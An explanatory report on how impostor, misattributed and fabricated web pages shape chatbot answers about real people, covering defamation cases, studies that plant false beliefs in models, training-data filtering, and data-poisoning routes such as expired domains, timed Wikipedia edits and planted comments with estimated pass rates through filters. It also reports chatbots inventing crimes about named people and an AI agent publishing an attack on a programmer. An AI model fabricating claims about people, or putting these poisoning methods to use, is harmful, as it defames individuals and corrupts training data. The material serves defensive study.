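# How fake and misattributed web pages change what language models say about real people and organisations

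## What it means for a model to believe something false about a real person

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about journalists, job applicants, companies and charities. The answers depend heavily on web pages, because developers train the models on them and many chatbots also look pages up to answer questions. Some of those pages are forged under a real name, and others are accurate but about somebody else. Either kind can change what a chatbot says about an entity, meaning the particular person, organisation, product or place that a name refers to.

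On 23 August 2025 Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making, found a profile of himself on ArchZine, an online magazine he had never heard of. It showed his photograph, an accurate biography, a link to his Instagram account and an email address at the magazine's domain. The articles under his name were clearly machine-written and ranged from invented current affairs to horoscopes. Kayser-Bril recounts in *An AI slop farm stole my identity* (2025) that Google News picked up the articles, which then appeared on his page at Muck Rack, a directory that gathers journalists' work automatically. After that, anyone who asked ChatGPT about him could get the false answer that he worked for a Bulgarian content farm.

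The small Bulgarian company that owns ArchZine ignored Kayser-Bril's emailed complaint. Microsoft's search engine Bing agreed to drop the articles from its index. Google refused, saying that the page obviously related to his current job and that he would have to prove he did not work at ArchZine. When he wrote again, it did not give him a clear answer. The Berlin data protection authority forwarded his complaint to its Bulgarian counterpart, and he heard nothing more. ArchZine acted only after lawyers in Paris sent it a letter listing the criminal penalties. It then promptly renamed the profile, using the stolen identity of a lawyer. The legal fees were roughly two weeks' pay at the minimum wage. Kayser-Bril also found another French investigative journalist and eight influencers whose identities ArchZine had taken. Two months later, many of the fake profiles were still online.

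He assumes that ArchZine wanted his name so that Google News would treat it as a journalistic outlet. If he is right, ChatGPT's false answer was an unintended by-product. Google's demand for proof points to the weakness that made it possible. Anyone can type a byline, and the page carried no dependable provenance (information about who published a text, where and when).

### From a page to an answer

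A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. An unusual surname takes several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a very large amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the penalty smaller. No step checks whether a sentence is true. If many pages place "Kayser-Bril" close to "ArchZine", the weights shift so that one name makes the other more likely.

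Fine-tuning follows pretraining and uses a smaller, chosen set of texts or conversations. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions, and researchers use it to plant a claim in a model without repeating pretraining. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone. That knowledge has a cutoff date because pages that appeared after the developer collected the training text did not affect the weights.

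In retrieval, the chatbot's software runs a search when the user asks a question and adds the text of the documents it fetches to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. Once a false page disappears from the search index, the software can no longer retrieve it for later answers, but a model that learned the claim in training keeps it.

Kayser-Bril does not report how ArchZine got into ChatGPT's answer. Retrieval seems more likely than pretraining, because he discovered the profile in August and published his account at the end of October, and developers usually collect pretraining text months before they release a model. But the profile may have been online before he discovered it, so pretraining is still possible.

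### Belief as behaviour

Researchers generally say that a model believes a claim when it answers and reasons as though the claim were true, without assuming anything about inner experience. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, state that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. The signs of belief are that the model asserts the claim when asked directly, relies on it when a question only touches on it, and maintains it when challenged.

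In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for all three with 24 false claims, which they planted one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F). The researchers asked the model openly about the claim, and also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. To apply pressure, they told the model that its fine-tuning had contained something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

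The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the claim. Claims written into the prompt affected the indirect tasks, but the model often dropped them when challenged. The researchers also tried knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The form they used altered only the parts of the network tied to the fact, and the changes seldom carried over to related questions. Synthetic document fine-tuning worked best. In this method, researchers generate many documents that treat the claim as true and train the model on them. Here they used 40,000, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The resulting beliefs mostly survived both the indirect questions and the arguments, but claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity applied it to physics problems, yet identified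 it as an error when asked to critique a text containing it. A model can therefore believe a claim when asked about it in one way and reject it when asked in another.

False claims about individuals are rarely that absurd. One of the 24 was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, which is untrue but plausible. A journalist's supposed job at a magazine is similar, because general knowledge gives no reason to doubt it.

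Sutradhar and Roger studied the difference between knowing a fact and being given it in a prompt. They put false facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and counted how often it acted on one without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions the unmodified model did so 9 per cent of the time; when it accepted a supplied fact, it nearly always cited the prompt. After fine-tuning on documents about ten thousand other facts, the figure was 86 per cent. A retrieved web page is also part of the model's input, so a chatbot that repeats a false page probably treats the claim as something it was given rather than something it knows, and would give it up more easily than a claim learned in pretraining. The comparison is loose, because a search result differs from a fact that the system prompt states as true.

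Kayser-Bril's account covers only the direct question. A tester could also ask the model indirectly, for example whether he would have a conflict of interest in reporting on content farms, or challenge it by pointing out that AlgorithmWatch lists him as staff and asking again. Both research teams also examined the models' internal activity for signs that a claim registered as false. That requires access to the weights, which OpenAI does not give out for the models behind ChatGPT, so outsiders can judge those models only by their behaviour.

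### Four kinds of contaminating material

ArchZine's articles are impostor content, which is text that someone publishes as if it came from a real person or organisation that did not produce it. Such text can still be accurate. In June 2026 the magazine *Science* ran an article on the heartbeat and the brain under the byline of Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist. It removed the article three months later, after editors learned that someone else had used her name and past work to sell it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, the article was accurate. A model trained on the page could learn sound science along with a false statement about who wrote it.

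A page can credit invented quotations and statistics to a real source without claiming that the source wrote the page. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) describes examples that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found in October 2025. The centre's staff had set up a software agent to sort Google Alerts and report news stories that cited the centre's research. Within a week the agent was finding unfamiliar sites that quoted the centre's director, Emily Bell, on the launch of Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. A site called Berawang News attributed two sentences to "Dr. Emily Bell", who never said them and does not have a doctorate. Two more sites, Leravi and Indian Defense Review, published other invented quotations. The website of a supposed Canadian technology firm, CML Technology, cited statistics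 from Tow Center reports that do not exist. Some of the pages were also impostor content. Berawang News used the name and career of a real journalist, John Anderson, and a site called Sriwijaya News credited its made-up quotations about American opinion on Israel to an article by the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour. The staff had no reason to think that any of the sites had many readers, but a page with few readers can still enter a search index or a training corpus.

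A true page can also do damage if a system attaches it to a namesake, a different entity with the same or nearly the same name. Google's AI summary described the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender, and a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled his concert because of it. Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reports that MacIsaac later learned the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. He sued Google and ended the suit in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). Both a namesake's record and an invented quotation count as misattributed content, which is text, true or false, that someone or something has attached to the wrong entity. The Tow Center's quotations were already wrong when the sites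 published them, while the mistake about MacIsaac happened when Google's software linked the articles about the other man to him.

The remaining kind is a false claim about someone that strangers make in their own publication. In December 2023, ClearStory.news, a site in a Russian disinformation network, claimed that the mother-in-law of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a $5 million mansion in Egypt, and that the reporter who revealed it had been murdered. Egyptian officials found no record of such a reporter, and the resort's owner denied the sale. In a 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, several chatbots cited the story anyway. Data poisoning means placing text in training data or a search index to change a model's output, and the poison rate is the share of training tokens that comes from the planted text. If Kayser-Bril is right about the motive,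 ArchZine's articles contaminated ChatGPT's answer but were not data poisoning in this sense.

One page can belong to several kinds at once. A fabricated report described by TechBriefly (2025) was impostor content because it imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24, and an invented quotation because it falsely quoted Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, as comparing Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

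### Hallucination

All of these errors start from a page, whereas in a hallucination the model produces a false statement that appears on no page. When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by the privacy organisation noyb. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb's staff searched newspaper archives and other sources and found nothing that could have prompted the story.

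A model trained to continue text plausibly will do so even when it has little information to draw on. Questions about private people often fall into a data void, where few or no reliable pages exist. There, the model is more likely to hallucinate, and a single false page can dominate the search results.

The remedies differ in these two cases. Holmen had no page to take down. ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer because it began to search the web for people's names, although noyb objects that the false data may remain inside the model. In MacIsaac's case, web search caused the error, since the summary drew on real articles about another man.

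Some errors fall between the two. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a long-serving court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as guilty of the crimes he had covered. No page accused him, but his name appeared alongside those crimes on real pages.

A hallucination can also end up on a web page. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, used AI tools to summarise reports and published quotations that the people named had never said, including one attributed to Emily Bell. A freelance reporter, Menno van den Bos, found fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts on Vandermeersch's newsletter, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). The news site Ars Technica also attributed invented sentences to the programmer Scott Shambaugh, in an article about his dispute with an AI agent that had posted an attack on him. Ars Technica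 admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the article. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot made them up because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it. A later model that learned those quotations from the article would be repeating a false source, so its error would no longer be a hallucination.

### Tracing an answer to its origin

The first step in tracing a false answer is to find out whether the chatbot searched the web. A reader can open any sources it lists and, if the chatbot allows it, ask again with search switched off. If the claim then disappears, it probably came from retrieval. The next step is to find a page that contains the claim and compare it with the facts.

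| Origin of the error | What a check would find |
|---|---|
| Impostor page | The page exists, and the person or organisation named as its author did not produce it |
| Invented quotation or statistic | The page exists, and the source it credits never made the statement |
| Namesake's facts | The page exists and is accurate about a different entity |
| Stranger's false claim | The page exists under its publisher's own name, and the claim is untrue |
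| Hallucination | No page contains the claim |

The bottom row is the hardest to establish because it requires proof that no source page existed, just as Google asked Kayser-Bril to prove that he had no job at ArchZine. A page may have gone offline after a developer copied it, or may never have appeared in a public search engine. Repeating the question helps a little, because an invented story should tend to vary between answers and a learned one to recur, but a model can also invent the same thing repeatedly. Asking the chatbot where it got the claim helps even less, because the reply is also generated text.

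The model's developer could search the training corpus for the name and the claim, and read the log of what the search tool fetched. But a match in the corpus would show only that the page was there. To show that the page caused the answer, the developer would have to train a comparable model without it and see whether the error went away.

Outsiders can do none of this with the main commercial chatbots. In a 2026 audit of voice assistants, NewsGuard noted that OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not disclose all the data and processes behind their products' answers, which made it hard to explain why the products differed. noyb alleges that OpenAI also fails to honour people's legal right to see the data it holds on them. The evidence in the Holmen case is therefore a search of public archives that found nothing, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*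 treats the origin of the story as unexplained.

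## How pages under a false name reach training data

Developers who release everything give the fullest accounts of how web pages become training text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and the software that prepared its training text. About three quarters of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly scans the public web and publishes each scan as an archive. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 scans and reduced them to a pool of 9.7 billion, from which it drew the web pages for training. None of the steps the team describes for web pages checks whether the name on a page is that of the person who wrote it.

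### Crawling and text extraction

A crawler is a program that requests web pages and saves them. Site owners can ask AI crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A crawler can therefore save imitations of a newspaper's pages but not the pages themselves.

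Developers reject some sites by address. The Olmo team used a blocklist of spam and adult sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a stricter policy of excluding domains under European Union sanctions. The excluded domains included those of the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than to attract readers. A blocklist only works once somebody has identified the site, and it blocks domains, not authors. It would not have stopped the article that a stranger sold under Caroline Williams's name, because *Science* published it.

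Next, extraction software removes the page's code, menus and photographs and keeps the main text. A byline may remain as plain text, in which case a forged one looks the same as a real one.

Common Crawl does not capture the advertisements that automated exchanges place, so an attacker cannot buy them to get text into training data drawn from it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when it runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents the crawler could not read. The little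 text that did appear in the page was Google's own topic links or stray code. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page themselves.

### Filters for form and style

The Olmo team then applied mechanical rules to remove documents that were too short or too long, contained too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves, or used common spam phrases. A language detector discarded everything not in English. Together with the blocklist, these rules removed 84.6 per cent of the documents, but a fluent article about horoscopes under a stolen byline would break none of the rules.

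After duplicates were removed, the remaining pages were scored by a quality classifier, a small program that learns from examples which words and phrases mark a good text. Its good examples were chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language, while its bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. Since chatbots wrote much of the text in the good examples, machine-written articles may well score higher than human ones.

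The score also affects how often a page appears in the training data. The Olmo team sorted pages by topic and quality, dropped the weakest and repeated the best. In *Olmo 3*'s example, the bottom 40 per cent is dropped and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. A polished impostor article could be kept and repeated as often as an honest one.

Several experiments confirm that such classifiers, which are supposed to measure educational value, also respond to presentation. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that when researchers hid test questions among ordinary web pages, a closely related classifier with similar training examples ranked every question from two standard benchmarks in the top 5 per cent. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information.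 Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried, and roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages that had failed now passed.

Deliberately false material also gets through filters. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed crawlers fluent nonsense, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the output of three of them in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Poison Fountain serves computer code with hidden mistakes. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of its code samples, yet 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 per cent of genuine code. The other two tools trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. Only 16.4 per cent of that text passed at first, but 91.9 per cent passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. They also found 564 documents from such tools in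 Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a public training dataset.

The Olmo team ran one check that concerns people, on the academic PDFs it collected separately. It used a language model to look for documents that exposed someone's private information, such as bank statements, and removed them. Documents of a kind that people normally publish, which would include a forged research report, could stay even if they contained names and employers.

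### Duplicates and rewriting

The Olmo team removed duplicate web text in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which were 67 per cent of what remained after the mechanical rules. The second compared short fingerprints of each document's wording to find near-copies, and kept only the most recently crawled document from each group. The third cut long passages that recurred across documents, leaving at least one copy of each.

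If a content farm copies a real article and changes the byline, the second pass treats the two pages as near-copies and keeps whichever one the crawler saved last, which may be the one with the false name. An impostor article with original text has no near-copy, so it stays in the data.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. To test whether planted text survives this, Graf and colleagues inserted various kinds of text into pages that had passed every filter, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in about 1 per cent of the documents, but claims that one company was better than a competitor, which read like ordinary opinion, survived in 65.3 per cent.

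For a later stage of training, the Olmo team used a language model to turn Reddit discussions on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion of that stage's 100 billion tokens. Rewriting text this way can remove the last sign of where a claim came from, because a multiple-choice question has no place for the name of the person who posted the answer.

### Expired domains and timed edits

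Researchers had studied the effects of poisoned data for years before *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an outsider could get such data into a large dataset.

The makers of image datasets often distribute them as a list of web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and a stranger can buy them and put up different pictures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Researchers bought several expired domains, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. Within six months they counted over 800 downloads into which they could have inserted their own pictures. They found no sign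 that anyone had tampered with the datasets this way.

The second way was to edit Wikipedia just before it was copied. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders work from snapshots, and a false edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. Wikipedia took its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. They made no edits themselves. From records of how quickly editors had reversed earlier changes, they estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles, though they acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Most of the other language editions they studied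 were easier targets.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a code that changes if the file does. The most popular download tool can now check these hashes. The check also rejects usable pictures, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million pictures were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The researchers also notified Wikipedia and suggested taking snapshots of pages in random order, or holding them back until editors had time to correct them.

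Neither remedy does much about impostor pages in Common Crawl. Its archive stores the text itself, so the buyer of an expired domain cannot alter an old scan, but the buyer's pages can still appear in the next one. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) searched for websites made up mostly of machine-generated prose and found many on old domains. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. A hash would only confirm that the posts had not changed since the crawler saved them. Carlini and colleagues concede that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with, and that any decision about which domains to trust is ad hoc.

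In a modern training set, the full Olmo 3 pool, Wikipedia accounts for only 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents, or 0.067 per cent.

### The odds for a planted comment

An attacker who wants to reach the rest of the web can write on other people's pages, and the easiest place to do that is the comment section. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

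P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The chance that a comment reaches training data depends on how likely it is that a crawled page has a place for comments, that the comment is still there after text extraction, and that the page then passes all the filters.

For the first, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl scan and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then worked on saved copies of pages, without posting anything on real websites. They replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the extraction software and filters that the Olmo team had released. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived extraction. The mechanical rules then let through 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English-language filters 40.4 per cent of those, and the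 quality classifier 47.1 per cent of what remained. Together, the filters let through about 5.5 per cent. The whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent.

An earlier experiment found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 random pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a simple script could do.

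The first factor is probably too high. It counts all pages with visible comments, but many of those do not let strangers post. In a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, had a form that worked without an account. For an attacker with no accounts, the estimate falls to about 0.03 per cent. Moderators and spam protection would reduce it further.

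The researchers point out that 0.13 per cent of documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes, but this is true only if the attacker tries every page in the crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average Common Crawl scan contains 2.74 billion captures, so the attacker would need to post over 90 million comments per scan. The two percentages also have different bases. The figure for comments is a share of raw crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the much smaller pool left after filtering, so the comments look rarer than they would be in the pool. Counting text instead of documents favours Wikipedia, whose documents average about 550 tokens in the Olmo pool, many times the length of a planted comment. The comparison does not describe a likely attack, but it does show that the open web is a much larger target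 than Wikipedia.

The content of a comment had little effect on whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted ones. The difference was small because the software scores the page as a whole, so a short comment benefits from the text around it. The researchers also had a language model revise comments, including defamatory ones about public figures, over several rounds to improve their chances, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

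These rates come from simulations with one open pipeline. Commercial laboratories may crawl more of the web or filter it more strictly, and Graf and colleagues could not test either possibility.

### From comments to whole websites

Someone who controls a website, as ArchZine's owner did, does not need anyone's comment section, so the first factor in the formula is 1. But Common Crawl must still save the site's pages, a step the formula leaves out because Graf and colleagues sampled pages that had already been saved. A new site with few links pointing to it may never be saved.

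The other two rates probably do not apply to articles. Extraction software looks for the main text of a page and sometimes discards comments as clutter, so more than 71.9 per cent of articles should survive. The language filter rejected most of the comment pages because much of the web is not in English, but an article in English would nearly always pass. Articles should also pass the mechanical rules more often. When He and Govindan applied a version of these rules to millions of Common Crawl pages, about 85 per cent of the English pages with at least 200 tokens of text passed.

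About 40 per cent of impostor articles would get through if they passed the mechanical rules at that rate and the quality classifier at the 47.1 per cent that Graf and colleagues measured. The equivalent figure for comments on pages that accept them is 4 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is rough because it combines rates from different samples and ignores duplicates. A content farm that produces thousands of articles from one template could get a much smaller share through, since the rules on repetition and near-copies would catch many of them. Nobody in these studies ran an actual impostor site through the pipeline, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

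### Generated sites in current crawls

Visokay and colleagues analysed more than 5 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans and estimated that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 27.5 per cent on the domains with the fewest important links and 11.6 per cent on the most central ones. A new impostor site would normally start in the first group.

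Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used that detector and another, and corrected for the errors of both. Their estimate for pages only in English, 32.8 per cent, is even further from Pew's. The upward trend is clear, but estimates of the level depend heavily on the method.

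He and Govindan classified whole websites and found that 20.9 per cent of those in Common Crawl from January to July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-generated prose. They regard this as a minimum because their detector misses text from the newest models. The detector flagged none of the 67 sites they made with a commercial website builder after its September 2026 update.

Their study also comes closest to measuring false authorship. They traced 18 of the generated sites, which had published over 290,000 posts in total, to a single advertising account. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with a generated portrait and a vague biography. Another site kept the same author's name for years while its articles became shorter and more formulaic, apparently because a language model had taken over the writing.

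Unlike Kayser-Bril's double, the invented authors did not take a real person's name, so they are not impostors in the same sense. Detectors cannot distinguish the two cases because they estimate only whether software wrote the text. Counting impostor pages would require information about their publishers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) shows that this can work for institutions. It matched a database of state-controlled news outlets against the FineWeb collections and found that such outlets supplied up to 17.8 per cent of the web text in Uyghur. Doing the same for individual journalists would require a reliable record of where each one actually publishes, which Muck Rack's automatic listings do not provide.

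## How facts attach to a name, and to the wrong person

Researchers who study the computation inside trained language models have worked out roughly how a model gets from a name to a fact. The weights contain no list of people with facts beside each name, so a false page in the training data does not add an entry to such a list. This research, together with counts of how often names appear in training text, helps explain why obscure people are easier to misdescribe than famous ones, and how models come to attribute one person's record to another.

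### From a name to an attribute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token i at layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

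where h is the hidden state. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one token's state at a time. The state of the last token in the final layer determines the probabilities of the next word.

To find out which states carry a fact, Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the first run they saved every hidden state. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of the name, which made the right answer less likely. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its saved value. The effect of that state is then

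indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, raised it by 8.7 points. The feed-forward blocks had a larger effect there than attention, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

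Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers receive a representation of the name and add properties the model has memorised, and that attention in the higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. As evidence, they edited the weights of one such block to change individual facts, for example so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

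*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar route in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Early attention units merge the parts of a name into its last token, and later ones extract an attribute and move it to the end of the prompt. For "Nicolas Kayser-Bril", the last token of the surname would have to represent the person before the middle layers could add an employer.

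The number of tokens in an unusual surname matters little in itself. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to reconstruct names from a model's hidden states, which worked best in the middle layers. Success depended mainly on how often the name appeared in a large training corpus, not on its number of tokens. Rare names tend to have more tokens, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

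### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that separates names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot. They questioned the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four types, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name component, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name component.

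These components influence whether the model refuses or answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it refused far fewer when they removed the component. When they strengthened the "known" component and asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the model invented details about him. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

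The signal reflects whether the model has something to recall, not whether what it recalls is true or about the right person. If enough false pages made an obscure name familiar, the signal would presumably favour answering over refusing. A question about a private citizen who shares a celebrity's name might also trigger it. Ferrando and colleagues tested neither possibility. However, *HalluSAE* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to hallucinations and identifies "entity confusion" as one function of the components involved.

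How a chatbot handles an unfamiliar name also depends on its developer. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models increasingly obscure questions. When models failed the hardest ones, they either answered wrongly or refused to answer. Wrong answers made up 98 to 99 per cent of these failures for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but 3 to 4 per cent for the small versions of GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11 per cent.

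A model that refuses a question may still have learned something about its subject. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of one set of obscure questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15 per cent. Li considers it plausible that the newer model still held many of the facts its predecessor gave. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" when someone asks about himself could therefore still repeat a false claim about him when the question is worded differently.

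### How many pages a fact needs

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of relevant documents in its training data. They used software that identifies entities to count the documents in several training corpora that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

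Pages that mention a person without the fact in question help a model answer correctly much less than pages that contain both. When the name and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents containing only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

The counts are approximate. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent contained the answer and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Human volunteers did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To test for cause and effect, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost only a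 few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly either. Some of the drop may have occurred because the second model had 30 per cent less training, which made it slightly worse overall.

Larger models have since learned rarer facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) reported that extra size helped mainly with popular facts and barely with obscure ones. In Li's more recent tests, accuracy across all levels of obscurity rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The best models now answer 22 to 28 per cent of his most obscure questions, including questions about researchers with only 10 to 50 citations. A model that can learn a true fact from very few pages can presumably also learn a false one from very few.

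Language models still give correct facts about famous people far more often than about obscure ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 36 models, without web search, on 4,685 people, products, organisations and other entities. Each question gave a name and a short description, such as a job and a field. Another model judged the replies and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that was not in the question and would be hard to guess. Each entity's score is the share of the 36 models that gave such a fact.

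| Group | Average share of models that recognised them |
|---|---|
| Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates | above 0.95 |
| Originators of named AI methods | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Listed authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
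| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

The exact scores depend on the wording of the question and on the judge, but the order of the groups stayed the same when the researchers used judges from other companies. People on the two author lists scored low even though they helped build well-known models and their names appear in widely read documents. A long list of names gives a model little to associate with each person. Products usually scored higher than their makers. The search company Perplexity scored 0.89, while its co-founders Aravind Srinivas and Johnny Ho scored 0.75 and 0.28. A model would therefore have much less existing knowledge to contradict a false page about Ho than one about Perplexity.

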